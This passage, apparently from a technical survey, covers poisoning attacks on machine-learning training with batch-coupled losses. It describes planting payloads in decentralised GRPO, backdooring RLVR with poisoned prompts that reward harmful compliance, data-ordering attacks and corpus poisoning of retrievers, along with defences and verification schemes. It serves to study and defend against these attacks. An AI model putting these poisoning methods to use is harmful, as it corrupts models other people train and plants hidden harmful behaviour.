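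A defender could instead add attack-like passages to the negatives. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested this defence against passages optimised to appear in search results. It generated one adversarial passage for each of 7,000 training pairs and fine-tuned a retriever with those passages as negatives. Adversarial passages then ranked first 7.9% less often, in relative terms, without harm to ordinary search.

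Adversarial training gave mixed results in *RAGuard*. It lowered attack success from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the collection was poisoned, but raised it from 6.1% to 9.1% when 5% was. Each test had only 33 to 190 queries that the attacker could target, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

Filtering the collection did not work well against the grammar backdoor. Long and colleagues scored passages for naturalness with the language model GPT-2, but the scores of planted and ordinary passages overlapped. Paraphrasing each query can remove the trigger, but it can also change what the user asked.

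### Planted examples that stay hard

Under a top-k loss, planted examples with very high losses push clean ones out of the top k, and when k is small, a small amount of poison can displace much of the clean data. Suppose the planted examples always have the highest losses, and the trainer keeps the top 4 in each batch of 64, as in the late stages of Ordered SGD. If 1% of the dataset is planted, planted examples take 16% of the places on average, by a binomial calculation. If 5% is planted, they take 71% of the places, and in about 40% of batches no clean example trains the model. Under an average loss, they would supply 1% and 5% of the terms.

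Keeping those losses high is difficult for the attacker, because training on an example normally lowers its loss until it drops out of the top k. An example whose label contradicts those of many similar clean examples would stay in the top k longer, because the model cannot easily fit both.

The closest experiments use random errors instead of an attacker. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the losses of the worst-fitted share of the data and so amounts to a top-k loss. They trained a small network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend. CVaR is meant to help groups that an average loss neglects, but the network trained with it was less accurate than one trained with the average loss, both overall and for the worst-off group. Its accuracy also jumped up and down during training while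 its loss fell steadily.

To find out whether outliers were responsible, Zhai and colleagues trained a model with the average loss, removed the 200 records it fitted worst, and repeated this five times. CVaR then trained well and stably on the remaining 4,049 records. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the model trained with the average loss performed only slightly worse, while CVaR became much less accurate and unstable again. *Contextures* (2025) explains that, in general, outliers tend to have high losses, so a method that concentrates on high losses also concentrates on outliers. An attacker who chose which labels to change, and how, could probably do more damage per record than random flips do, though few attackers could alter a fifth of a dataset.

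Skipping the very largest losses, as Hu, Ying and colleagues do, can help. DORO does this within each batch, and it improved both the accuracy and the stability of CVaR on the original COMPAS data. *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020) points out that averaging the top k only dilutes outliers, while skipping the highest losses can exclude them completely if the trainer knows what share of the data they make up, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) derives an error bound for CVaR that includes error from adversarial corruption that no correction can remove. Its robust estimator is practical only when the model has few dimensions.

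### Planted examples that look easy

Under a trimmed loss, a planted example with a very high loss never trains the model, but it uses up part of the discard quota. If a trainer discards the 2% of examples with the highest loss and these decoys fill that 2%, poison with a moderately high loss stays in. Poison with a low loss also stays in, taking places that clean data would otherwise fill.

Trimming worked well in Shen and Sanghavi's backdoor test. They planted 250 marked images among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, or 0.5%, and discarded 2% of the data, more than enough to cover all the poison. In four tests with different pairs of classes, attack success fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 90%. The method performed poorly without several early rounds of short training, probably because longer training let the network fit the planted images, which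 lowered their losses.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) is based on the opposite observation, that the losses of backdoor examples fall fastest. Trimming by loss would keep those examples. The difference in poisoning rates may explain the conflict. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* gives 10% as a typical rate, 20 times the rate in Shen and Sanghavi's test, and a network could learn a trigger sooner if it sees it more often. A defender who does not know the poisoning rate therefore cannot be sure whether to discard the examples with the highest losses or those with the lowest.

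The defender must also guess how many examples to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) poisoned 4% of three datasets and then trimmed different shares. Predictions got worse with too little trimming, which left poison in the data, and with too much, which removed good examples. The paper's own defence searches for the right share instead of assuming it.

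*Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced TRIM, a trimming defence for regression, the prediction of numbers. The paper proved that the best possible trimmed model fits most of the clean data well, whatever poison the attacker chose, though TRIM's repeated trimming and refitting may not find that model.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes a case where repeated trimming goes wrong from the first step. The task is to estimate an average in many dimensions. Clean points scatter in all directions around the true average, while the outliers sit together at one distant point. Trimming starts from the average of all the data, which the outliers have shifted towards them. Suppose 10% of the points are outliers and the clean ones follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The loss, which is the squared distance from the starting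 average, is about 0.81d for an outlier and 1.01d for a clean point. Trimming therefore discards clean points first, and the next average moves closer to the outliers.

### A bad page in a ranked list

Under ListMLE, an irrelevant page can help another page move up the results. In the earlier example with pages A, B and C, adding the irrelevant page D reversed the gradient on C. It also left C with a stronger upward push than B, at 0.63 compared with 0.49, so C gains on B even though B belongs above it. (These are the changes the loss asks for. The actual scores share a network, so they may move differently.)

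The planted page can have this effect even when it scores lower than C. By the same calculation, the gradient on C changes direction once D scores above about −0.7, while C scores 0. A page that looks like a harmless poor result could therefore change how the ranker scores a competitor.

Few experiments test this effect directly or measure deliberate poisoning of top-k training. The nearest experiment on search rankers is in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023), where many users' devices jointly trained a ranker from clicks and 10% to 40% of the devices were malicious. Attacks did more damage when more devices were malicious, and they needed more malicious devices to succeed when honest users clicked only on relevant results. Each attacker controlled a whole device's data, so the experiment does not show how one planted page affects the others in its list.

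*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (2023) studies fake clicks and altered result lists. Its rankers learn which items to display by trial and error, without a listwise loss, so they lack this kind of coupling.

### Poisoned answers in a shared group

In decentralised GRPO, several participants write completions, exchange them as text, and train their own copies of a model on the whole collection. Blagoev and colleagues showed in November 2025 that one dishonest participant can poison the others' models by submitting completions that contain a correct final answer and a payload, the content the attacker wants the other models to learn. The reward rule checks the format and the final answer, so these completions receive the full reward. Because GRPO applies one advantage to the whole completion, training reinforces the payload along with the answer.

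In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious and the group for each prompt had 12 completions. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the results are averages over five runs. One attack put the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning. After about 40 training iterations, almost 100% of the honest models' completions contained it. An attack on programming tasks inserted a library that the attacker might control, and succeeded in just over 50% of completions. Other attacks taught the models that 2 + 2 = 5, with about 90% success, or made them write answers more than twice as long as necessary.

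Withholding the correct answers from participants did not prevent the attacks, because the attacker could generate several solutions to a problem and assume the most common answer was right.

#### How the reward divides the weight

A short derivation shows how much influence the rewarded completions have. If a share q of the G completions earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each success has, as before, an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). The total positive weight is therefore

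qG × √((1 − q)/q) = G√(q(1 − q))

This total is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when all the completions succeed or all fail. In a group of 12 completions, the total is 3.3 with one success, 5.2 with three and 6.0 with six.

In an appendix, Blagoev et al. plot the same quantity divided by G, assuming that every poisoned completion earns 1 and every honest one earns 0. Their curve also peaks when half the group is poisoned, and they note that the effect is still fairly strong when a fifth is. The formula gives 80% of the maximum at a fifth.

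That assumption favours the attacker because the poisoned completions then receive all the positive weight. When honest completions also succeed, they receive some of it. The next table applies the advantage formula to a group of 12 completions, including three poisoned ones that are all correct.

| Correct honest completions, out of 9 | Advantage of each poisoned completion | Total weight of the three |
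|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

The attack is therefore strongest early in training, or on difficult problems, when honest models often fail. Blagoev and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave honest completions varying rewards, in a second appendix. Most of their attacks also took longer to succeed on a better model with 3 billion parameters. With all-or-nothing rewards, the attacker's best share of the group is a half when honest completions always fail, and it rises towards two thirds when they almost always succeed.

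#### Why useless answers help the attacker

A failed completion lowers the group's mean reward, which raises the advantage of every successful completion. The failed completion's own advantage is negative, so training makes its text less likely. If the failed completion does not contain the payload, both effects make the payload more likely. If it does, its negative weight cancels part of the positive weight on the successful poisoned completions.

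The advantages of all the completions that contain the payload add up to

G × (covariance between containing the payload and the reward) / (standard deviation of the reward)

The model is therefore pushed towards the payload only when completions with the payload earn more, on average, than those without it. (The full gradient also depends on the length of each completion and on how likely the model already finds its text.)

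This matters most when each participant answers its own prompts, because the attacker then writes a whole group. If all 12 completions were poisoned and correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that the attacker should make half the group gibberish, which contains none of the payload but gives the poisoned completions a nonzero advantage.

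Small numbers of attackers are also more dangerous when they control whole groups. The 2 + 2 = 5 attack, in which participants answered separate prompts, remained nearly as effective when the share of malicious participants fell. When participants answered the same prompts, the inserted-phrase attack failed at very low malicious shares because every group contained honest completions.

#### Two defences

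A common way to limit change during reinforcement learning is to penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. That penalty gave minimal protection here, so Blagoev et al. proposed two other defences. In the first, each honest participant checks whether every token in a submitted completion is among the 50 most likely at that point under its own model. In the second, the trainer sets the reward to zero for any completion that a separate language model with 14 billion parameters labels malicious.

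| Attack | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Stops it | Stops it |
| Library inserted into code | Stops it | Stops it |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Misses it | Attack succeeds until about iteration 50, then fades |
| Needlessly long answers | Misses it | Misses it |

The token check misses the false sum because "5" is plausible enough to be among the top 50 tokens. It misses the long answers because the attacker takes them from the trained model. The check also requires all participants to have the same model. If they also shared their random seeds and could reproduce one another's calculations exactly, they could verify every completion, but Blagoev and colleagues did not implement this.

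The judge marks a poisoned completion, which contains the payload, as a failure. That completion's advantage is then negative whenever another completion in the group succeeds, so training makes the model less likely to produce the payload. This may be why the models eventually unlearned the false sum.

Mistakes by the judge have the opposite effect. In one test, it accepted only about 75% of the correct reference solutions. Each correct completion it rejects counts as a failure that lacks the payload, which increases the advantage of any poisoned completion it accepts. In that test, the judge accepted 1.5% of the completions with false sums and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase. When it gave a verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of them even though it reasoned first.

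The honest models judged their own training data poorly. Training had rewarded them only for answering correctly, never for judging correctly, and they ended up accepting every completion. For the long answers, Blagoev and colleagues recommend a length limit suited to the task.

### When one trusted operator generates the answers

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that centralised training removes this route of attack. If a trusted operator generates every completion and a fixed rule scores it, an outsider cannot submit poisoned completions or corrupt human preference labels. They accept that the decentralised attack works, but say it falls outside the conditions they study. Their argument holds for completions and preference labels, but prompts, answer keys and reward systems may still come from other people.

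Replacing the fixed rule with a reward model, which learns to score answers from human preferences, would make training depend on preference labels again. Sanderson and colleagues tested poisoned reward models with PPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method that does not compare completions within a group. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on its own. In their larger models, it produced a working backdoor when the attacker had also poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in an earlier training stage. Ordinary PPO training would have suppressed that earlier poison.

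The operator may also need outside computers to run the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), each participant holds one slice of the model, and an attacker who controls a middle slice can insert a backdoor without seeing the text. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but the paper argues that the attack would also apply to reinforcement learning.

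Incorrect answer keys and faulty program tests can corrupt a fixed reward rule. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier claims that this kind of training tolerates many wrong rewards. On genuinely noisy data, two training methods more advanced than basic GRPO failed to outperform it. The advantage formula suggests that the type of error matters. If no completion matches a wrong key, all rewards are zero and that prompt has no effect. If one completion in 12 matches it, that completion gets an advantage of 3.3, and any correct ones count as failures. An attacker would therefore gain more from a plausible wrong answer than from a random one.

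An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning prompts alone, even when the operator controls everything else. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, and left the reward rule, the answer checker and the generation of completions untouched. On these prompts, complying with a harmful request earned the reward and refusing did not. The operator's own model then wrote the harmful completions, and GRPO reinforced them. Across five models and three kinds of task, the trigger produced harmful answers in 60% to 76% of trials, compared with 9% to 25% before training. Behaviour without the trigger changed little, and 200 prompts remained enough as the clean dataset grew.

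Guo and colleagues used other models as stand-ins for the target and chose the prompts for which attack success varied most between sampled completions. For all-or-nothing rewards, the total positive weight in a group is G times the standard deviation of the rewards, so this selection rule favours prompts that can change the model most. Removing the rule reduced attack success from 72.0% to 53.5% on one benchmark of harmful requests, and by about 16 percentage points on each of two others.

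Supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses a decomposable loss, reached 67% success with 50 poisoned examples, while GRPO reached 69% with 200. With 200 examples each, however, the GRPO backdoor extended to unfamiliar kinds of harmful behaviour in 82% of trials, compared with 39% for fine-tuning. This comparison does not isolate the effect of batch coupling, because GRPO also trains the model on its own answers, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate text that someone else supplied. The GRPO attack's main practical weakness is its trigger, a long set of instructions that is easier to detect than the short phrases that work with fine-tuning.

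## Attacks that change only which examples share a batch

An attacker who controls how training data reach a model can choose when each record arrives and which others arrive with it, without changing any record. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) lists places where such an attacker could hide: the disk, the operating system, the storage manager, and the code that draws random samples or loads data in advance. In a large training run, different organisations may control these parts. Checking the dataset would not reveal the attack, because all the data are genuine.

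Their experiments used decomposable losses. A batch-coupled loss should give the same attacker more control over each example's gradient.

### Sorting the data by difficulty

The attacker lets one epoch (a full pass through the data) run normally and records the batches. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model, because a small substitute model trained on the same batches estimates the losses well enough. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the data by those losses. Reordering changes the order of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling sorts the individual examples, so each batch contains examples of similar difficulty. Replacement repeats some examples and withholds others.

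Shumailov and colleagues tried four ways of sorting examples on two sets of photographs and on AG News, a set of news articles labelled by topic. The table shows test accuracy under the most damaging of the four, with batches of 32.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, same batches every epoch | 78.2% | 51.5% | 90.4% |
| Reordering, new batches every epoch | 89.4% | 72.4% | 90.1% |
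| Reshuffling, data stored from the first epoch | 26.1% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| Reshuffling, fresh data every epoch | 10.6% | 56.6% | 49.7% |

On CIFAR-10, reordering lowered accuracy by up to 12 percentage points and reshuffling by up to 64 when the attacker reused the stored data. The 64-point figure understates the damage because it uses the model's 26.1% accuracy after the first epoch, before the attack began. In later epochs, the model did little better than chance.

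The 12-point drop in accuracy probably overstates the effect of order. The attacker in that test replayed stored images with the same random crops and rotations each time, and the model reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data while doing much worse on new images. With newly drawn batches, which also had new crops and rotations, reordering lowered accuracy by less than 2 points at every batch size tested. Most of the original drop may have come from repeating identical data.

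Later work gives the attack mixed support. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) derives convergence rates for training in which an adversary chooses the order of the data, and concludes that they explain the lost accuracy and longer training under reshuffling. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose and ordered the first 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to push part of a network towards inactivity. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%, in a single run of each condition. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) judges that reordering alone is unlikely to achieve the harder goal of steering training towards a particular set of parameters.

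#### A backdoor made of clean images

To plant a backdoor by replacement, the attacker computes the gradient that a batch of mislabelled images with a trigger would produce. The attacker then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient and supplies it instead, so the trigger never appears in training. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 candidate batches for each substitution.

With a flag-like pattern as the trigger and batches of 32, the backdoor succeeded in 91% of trials when the attacker had access to the model and 56% without it. With batches of 128, the figures were 69% and 68%. The 91% and 68% are the best results for each kind of attacker. Success rates also varied by 13 to 21 percentage points between target classes. A trigger of nine white lines succeeded much less often, at 34% with access and 18% without, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on images that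 actually carried the trigger gave a success rate of over 99%.

#### A hidden coupling in the image tests

The image networks may also have had coupling between examples in a batch, since a standard ResNet contains batch normalisation. In *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization*, Wu, Yun and Sra (2023) prove that a simple network with batch normalisation, trained on one fixed shuffle, converges to the optimum of a "distorted" loss that depends on the shuffle. In their experiments, a ResNet-18 also usually trained more slowly with a fixed shuffle than with a new shuffle every epoch.

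However, sorting can do harm without this channel. Shumailov and colleagues' text model was a simple stack of fully connected layers, and reshuffling still lowered its performance by 34 points. Sorted data also kept a linear regression with two parameters from converging to the correct solution.

### Why order is a second-order effect

Shumailov and colleagues explain the attack by expanding one epoch in powers of the learning rate η, which sets the size of each step. Let gⱼ be the gradient of batch j's loss and Hⱼ the matrix of its second derivatives, both measured at the parameters θ₁ with which the epoch starts. After N batches, the parameters are

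θ₁ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼgₖ + higher-order terms

where the inner sum covers the batches k that came before j. An earlier batch moves the parameters by −ηgₖ, which changes the later batch's gradient by about −ηHⱼgₖ. The later step multiplies that change by −η again.

The first-order term is the sum of the batch gradients, so it doesn't depend on the order of the batches. Batch order first matters in the second-order term, where swapping batches 1 and 2, for example, replaces H₂g₁ with H₁g₂.

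For a decomposable loss, the first-order term is also the same however the attacker divides the examples into equal batches, because each example contributes its gradient exactly once. Reshuffling therefore also works through the second-order term. Shumailov and colleagues attribute its greater effect to the larger differences between batches when each batch holds examples of similar loss. Replacement does change the first-order term, because it counts repeated examples several times and omits withheld ones.

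An epoch of N batches has N(N − 1)/2 second-order terms, which can add up to a large effect if they point the same way. In *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a network learned arithmetic modulo 9,973 from 0.3% of the possible inputs. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy within 659 epochs, while reshuffling the same examples every epoch gave 0.30% test accuracy after 5,000 epochs. Another order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning altogether. The result may not carry over to photographs or text, because this task has a regular structure that a fixed order can reinforce.

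### Coupling makes the split a first-order effect

The rest of this argument is a derivation, not an experimental result. Under a batch-coupled loss, the gradient gⱼ depends on which examples are in batch j, so the sum of these gradients depends on how the attacker splits the data into batches.

Suppose a model trains on four captioned photographs, of a dog, a puppy, a bus and a bowl of soup, in batches of two, using InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. As in the three-candidate example, each photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption, and the dog and puppy photographs have a similarity of 0.6 to each other's captions. All other similarities are 0.1. The wrong caption then gets a softmax weight of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 if the dog and puppy share a batch, and 1/(1 + e⁷) = 0.0009 in any other pairing. With two candidates, the pull on the true pair equals that weight.

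| Pull at the starting parameters | Dog with puppy, bus with soup | Dog with bus, puppy with soup |
|---|---|---|
| Dog pair | 0.119 | 0.0009 |
| Puppy pair | 0.119 | 0.0009 |
| Bus pair | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Soup pair | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Total for the epoch | 0.240 | 0.0036 |

(The figures omit the common factor 1/τ and cover only the half of the loss that has photographs as anchors.)

Both splits use the same four examples once each, but the total pull differs by a factor of 66. The direction also differs, because training pushes the dog photograph away from the puppy caption only if they share a batch. With an ordinary classification loss, the two columns would be identical.

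Lowering the learning rate gives less protection against these attacks under InfoNCE than under an ordinary loss. Suppose a trainer halves the rate and doubles the number of epochs. Under an ordinary loss, the effect of example order is second-order in the learning rate, so it falls to a quarter in each epoch and to half over the whole run. Under InfoNCE, the effect of a fixed split into batches is first-order, so it halves in each epoch but stays the same over the whole run, because the attacker has changed the objective.

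Cho and colleagues prove that, in the cases they analyse, the contrastive batch loss has the same best solution as the full loss when training covers every possible batch equally, even though the two losses differ. With batches of two, leaving out any one of the possible batches changes the best solution, so an attacker can change it by never putting the dog and the puppy in the same batch. But the proof treats each embedding as freely adjustable and assumes enough dimensions to spread them all evenly apart. A real network computes every embedding with shared parameters, so it might learn to separate dogs from puppies using other photographs.

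In a large dataset, an attacker would usually gain more by bringing two examples together than by keeping them apart. With 400 million pairs and batches of 32,768, as in CLIP's training, two given pairs share a batch about once in 12,000 epochs under random sampling, so keeping them apart changes almost nothing. Putting them together every epoch adds a comparison that would otherwise hardly ever occur. An attacker who wanted to deprive the dog photograph of hard negatives would have to keep every caption that resembles its own out of its batches.

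#### Other coupled losses

The pairwise sigmoid loss also compares the dog with the puppy only if they share a batch, so its first-order term depends on the split. So does that of a top-k loss. Suppose a trainer keeps only the higher-loss example in each batch of two, and four examples have losses of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the first two share a batch, the model trains on the examples with losses of 3 and 1, but if the first and third share a batch, it trains on those with losses of 3 and 2.

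With MoCo's memory queue, changing only the order of the batches also changes each image's negatives, so batch order has a first-order effect on training. GRPO and ListMLE are less exposed to a sampler that moves whole prompts or queries between batches, since each prompt's completions and each query's list of pages stay together.

### Evidence from samplers designed to help

No published experiment appears to have tested a hostile sampler on a contrastive or ranking loss. But researchers have chosen batches to improve contrastive training, and their results show how much batch composition can matter.

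In *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (2024), Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues start each update with up to 327,680 image-text pairs and keep 32,768. They score candidates by the current model's loss minus that of a reference model trained on carefully curated data. A high score indicates a pair the model has not yet learned but could. Their method, JEST, fills the batch in 16 chunks, each time rescoring the remaining candidates against the pairs already chosen.

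JEST matched a model trained on 40 billion examples with up to 13 times fewer updates, and a more efficient version used about a tenth of the computation. In a smaller test that discarded 90% of the candidates, the model needed 0.67 billion training examples to perform as well as it did with 3 billion drawn at random. Final performance also rose by up to 6%. Scoring each pair separately did not produce the same improvement as selection became stricter, which suggests that the combination of pairs matters. But JEST also changes which data the model sees, which makes it a form of replacement in the attacker's terms, so its gains do not measure the effect of batch composition alone.

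*Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining* (Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of which examples share a batch. Its method, B3, rearranges a training set without adding negatives to it. A teacher model ranks every candidate answer for each query, and a clustering algorithm groups examples that are hard negatives for one another. The method skips the highest-ranked candidates, typically the top 30 or 70, because many of them are correct answers that the loss would treat as wrong (false negatives).

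With batches of 1,024 and the same computation, B3 averaged 67.9% over 36 tasks, compared with 65.4% for random batches. At small batch sizes, where random batches contain few hard negatives, the gap exceeded 14 points. Skipping fewer of the top candidates worsened results, especially in small batches.

The sampler can also influence which tasks a model does well. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes a sampler with an adjustable scoring rule, tested on data from a collection of 128 million captioned images. One version favours batches that cover many concepts and suits classification, while another favours images that show many objects and suits retrieval. Both perform much better than random sampling.

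These gains do not show that a hostile sampler could do equal harm. Random batches from a large dataset already consist mostly of easy negatives, so making the negatives easier might do little damage. Grouping false negatives looks more promising for an attacker. In *Learning by Sorting* (2023), a model trained with a sorting-based contrastive loss scored 55.3% on a nearest-neighbour test with ordinary batches and 51.5% with batches containing many false negatives. The score of a simple classifier built on its embeddings fell from 69.2% to 67.6%. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the attack, and the damage was modest, though nobody had optimised the batches to maximise it.

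### Verifying the sampler

Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. A pseudo-random generator turns a starting number, called a seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers, so anyone with the seed, the data and the sampling code can reproduce the batches. A trainer who chooses the seed could still try many seeds and keep a favourable one.

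Several schemes take away the trainer's choice of data order. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the dataset, so changing a single bit of the data produces an unrelated order. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), shared randomness determines every batch, and the trainer records cryptographic fingerprints of the model during training so that someone who repeats the training can compare results.

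Repeating the training requires access to the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without disclosing its inputs. The trainer commits to the data and their order, then proves that each update followed from them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lets the trainer either publish the seed that fixes the sampling or use it in the proof without revealing it.

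A seed shows which examples the sampler requested, but a compromised disk could return different ones. To catch this, an auditor must check the data actually used, either by repeating the updates or by tying each proof to fingerprints of the records. These checks do not detect planted data that the trainer committed to in good faith, a limit that *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* acknowledges. Reproducing batches chosen by a method like B3 requires the teacher model and the clustering code as well as a seed. Thirukovalluru and colleagues note that trainers can store such batches on disk, where an attacker might edit them.

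A sampler's published rule can also be bad, even if the sampler follows it exactly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched public code and found 290 files that divide the data into batches before shuffling, compared with about 10,800 that shuffle first. Batching first changes the order of the batches but keeps the same examples together. Under a contrastive loss, most pairs of examples would then never be compared, and confirming that the seed is correct would not reveal the problem.

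A trainer could instead compare each batch's mix of classes, losses and similarities with what random sampling would give. The comparison should expose reshuffling by loss, because the examples in each batch would be unusually alike, but would miss reordering, which leaves every batch as random as before. LeDoux reports that gradient statistics within batches did not distinguish structured orders from random ones.

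For a coupled loss, such checks would detect some splits much more easily than others. In a training run like Carlini and Terzis's, two given examples have about a 1% chance of ever sharing a batch. If the trainer has a log of every batch, a pair that shares one in every epoch is suspicious. Most pairs never do, so the trainer could not tell from the log that an attacker had kept a particular pair apart. An attacker who separated thousands of similar examples would be easier to catch, because the batches would contain fewer similar pairs than expected by chance.

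## Influence functions for losses that do not split by example

Batch logs show which examples were trained on together, but not how much any of them changed the model. Influence functions estimate this effect from the trained model. The classical formula reweights one example's loss term, which works only if that term contains everything the example contributed to the loss. Two newer formulas extend the method to coupled losses, but the evidence for them so far comes from small models and light fine-tuning.

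### Weighting one example's loss

Suppose the training loss is a plain sum over examples, with a weight wᵢ in front of each term:

L(θ, w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓᵢ for the loss on example i. Each weight wᵢ is 1 in normal training, and setting it to 0 removes example i.

At the trained parameters θ̂, which minimise the loss, the total gradient is zero:

Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0

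If wᵢ changes slightly, θ̂ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Each unit of extra weight adds ∇ℓᵢ to the sum. The movement of the parameters adds H times the distance moved, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the total loss. The two additions have to cancel, so

dθ̂/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

Removing the example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated change in the parameters is +H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. Multiplying this by the gradient of another quantity, such as the loss on a test example, estimates how that quantity would change.

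A model with a single parameter that minimises half the sum of squared distances to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 has its optimum at their average, 4. The curvature H is also 4, because each number contributes 1. The gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the influence function formula gives an estimated change of −6/4 = −1.5 when that number is removed. The true change is −2, since the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small in magnitude because H still includes the removed number's curvature. Dividing by the remaining curvature of 3 gives exactly −2.

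This error is small when each example contributes little to the curvature, but it can matter in models with many parameters. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) corrects each example's estimate in this way, then sums the results to predict the effect of removing a group. The sum is still approximate. Removing both 3 and 10 produces a true change of −2.5, while the classical formula gives −1.25 and the rescaled one −1.67.

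### When a record appears in other terms

Under InfoNCE, a weight on the puppy pair's loss term affects only the term in which that pair is the positive. In the earlier example, removing the puppy caption from the batch cut the pull on the dog pair from 0.120 to 0.0009. Setting the puppy pair's weight to zero leaves that pull at 0.120, because the caption is still in the denominator of the dog pair's loss term. The classical formula therefore estimates the effect of no longer training on the puppy pair while keeping its caption as a wrong answer for other photographs, whereas deleting the record would also remove the caption as a wrong answer.

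Cox regression provides a more extreme case. Many medical studies end before some patients die, or lose contact with them. Such patients are called censored, and the loss has no term for them:

L = −Σᵢ ( θ·xᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(θ·xⱼ) )

The outer sum covers only patients who died, and the inner sum covers everyone still at risk when patient i died. A censored patient appears only in inner sums and has no term of their own, so a method that weights only a record's own term would give every censored patient an influence of zero.

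Deng and colleagues used a method that handles coupling to list the five most influential training patients for each of two test patients. Four of those ten were censored. All four resembled their test patient and had long recorded survival times, so removing them would raise that patient's estimated risk.

### Deleting a record from the whole loss

The Versatile Influence Function (VIF) of Deng and colleagues replaces the weights with a presence vector b, which has a 1 for each record used in training and a 0 for each record left out. Changing a record's entry to 0 removes the record from every term in which it occurs.

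An entry cannot lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the small change of weight that the classical derivation needs. Deng and colleagues therefore went back to a more general definition from robust statistics, the study of how sensitive estimates are to unusual data. It treats the trained parameters as a function of the data distribution P and mixes in a small share ε of another distribution Q:

influence = limit, as ε → 0, of [ θ̂((1 − ε)P + εQ) − θ̂(P) ] / ε

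This limit equals −H⁻¹ times the rate at which the loss gradient changes as Q is mixed in, by the same zero-gradient argument as before. Statisticians have derived this limit by hand for many estimators, including Cox regression in 1985, but the derivation has to be redone for each new loss.

VIF avoids the derivation by taking the whole step at once. It sets Q to the dataset without record i, and ε to 1, so the mixture goes all the way from the full dataset to the reduced one. The limit then becomes a subtraction, and the estimated change in the parameters from removing record i is

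H⁻¹ ∇[ L(θ̂, all records) − L(θ̂, all records except i) ]

(Deng and colleagues multiply this by −n, where n is the number of records, which changes the sign convention and the scale but not the relative sizes of the scores.)

The formula evaluates both losses at the model's existing parameters, so it needs no retraining. When the loss is a plain sum over examples, every term except ℓᵢ cancels, leaving exactly the classical formula. Taking the whole step adds no error in this case because the gradient changes linearly with the mixture. For Cox regression, Deng and colleagues prove that the gap between VIF and the exact 1985 formula shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but they give no general guarantee for other losses.

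#### How well it predicts retraining

To test VIF, Deng and colleagues removed individual records, retrained, and compared the actual changes with those VIF predicted. Retraining is partly random, so they also measured how well two sets of retraining runs with different random seeds agreed.

| Task and dataset | Correlation of VIF with retraining | Correlation between two retrainings | Speed-up over retraining |
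|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression, METABRIC | 0.997 | 0.997 | 593 times |
| Cox regression, SUPPORT | 0.943 | 0.955 | 1,097 times |
| Ranking, Mediamill | 0.823 | 0.999 | 20 times |
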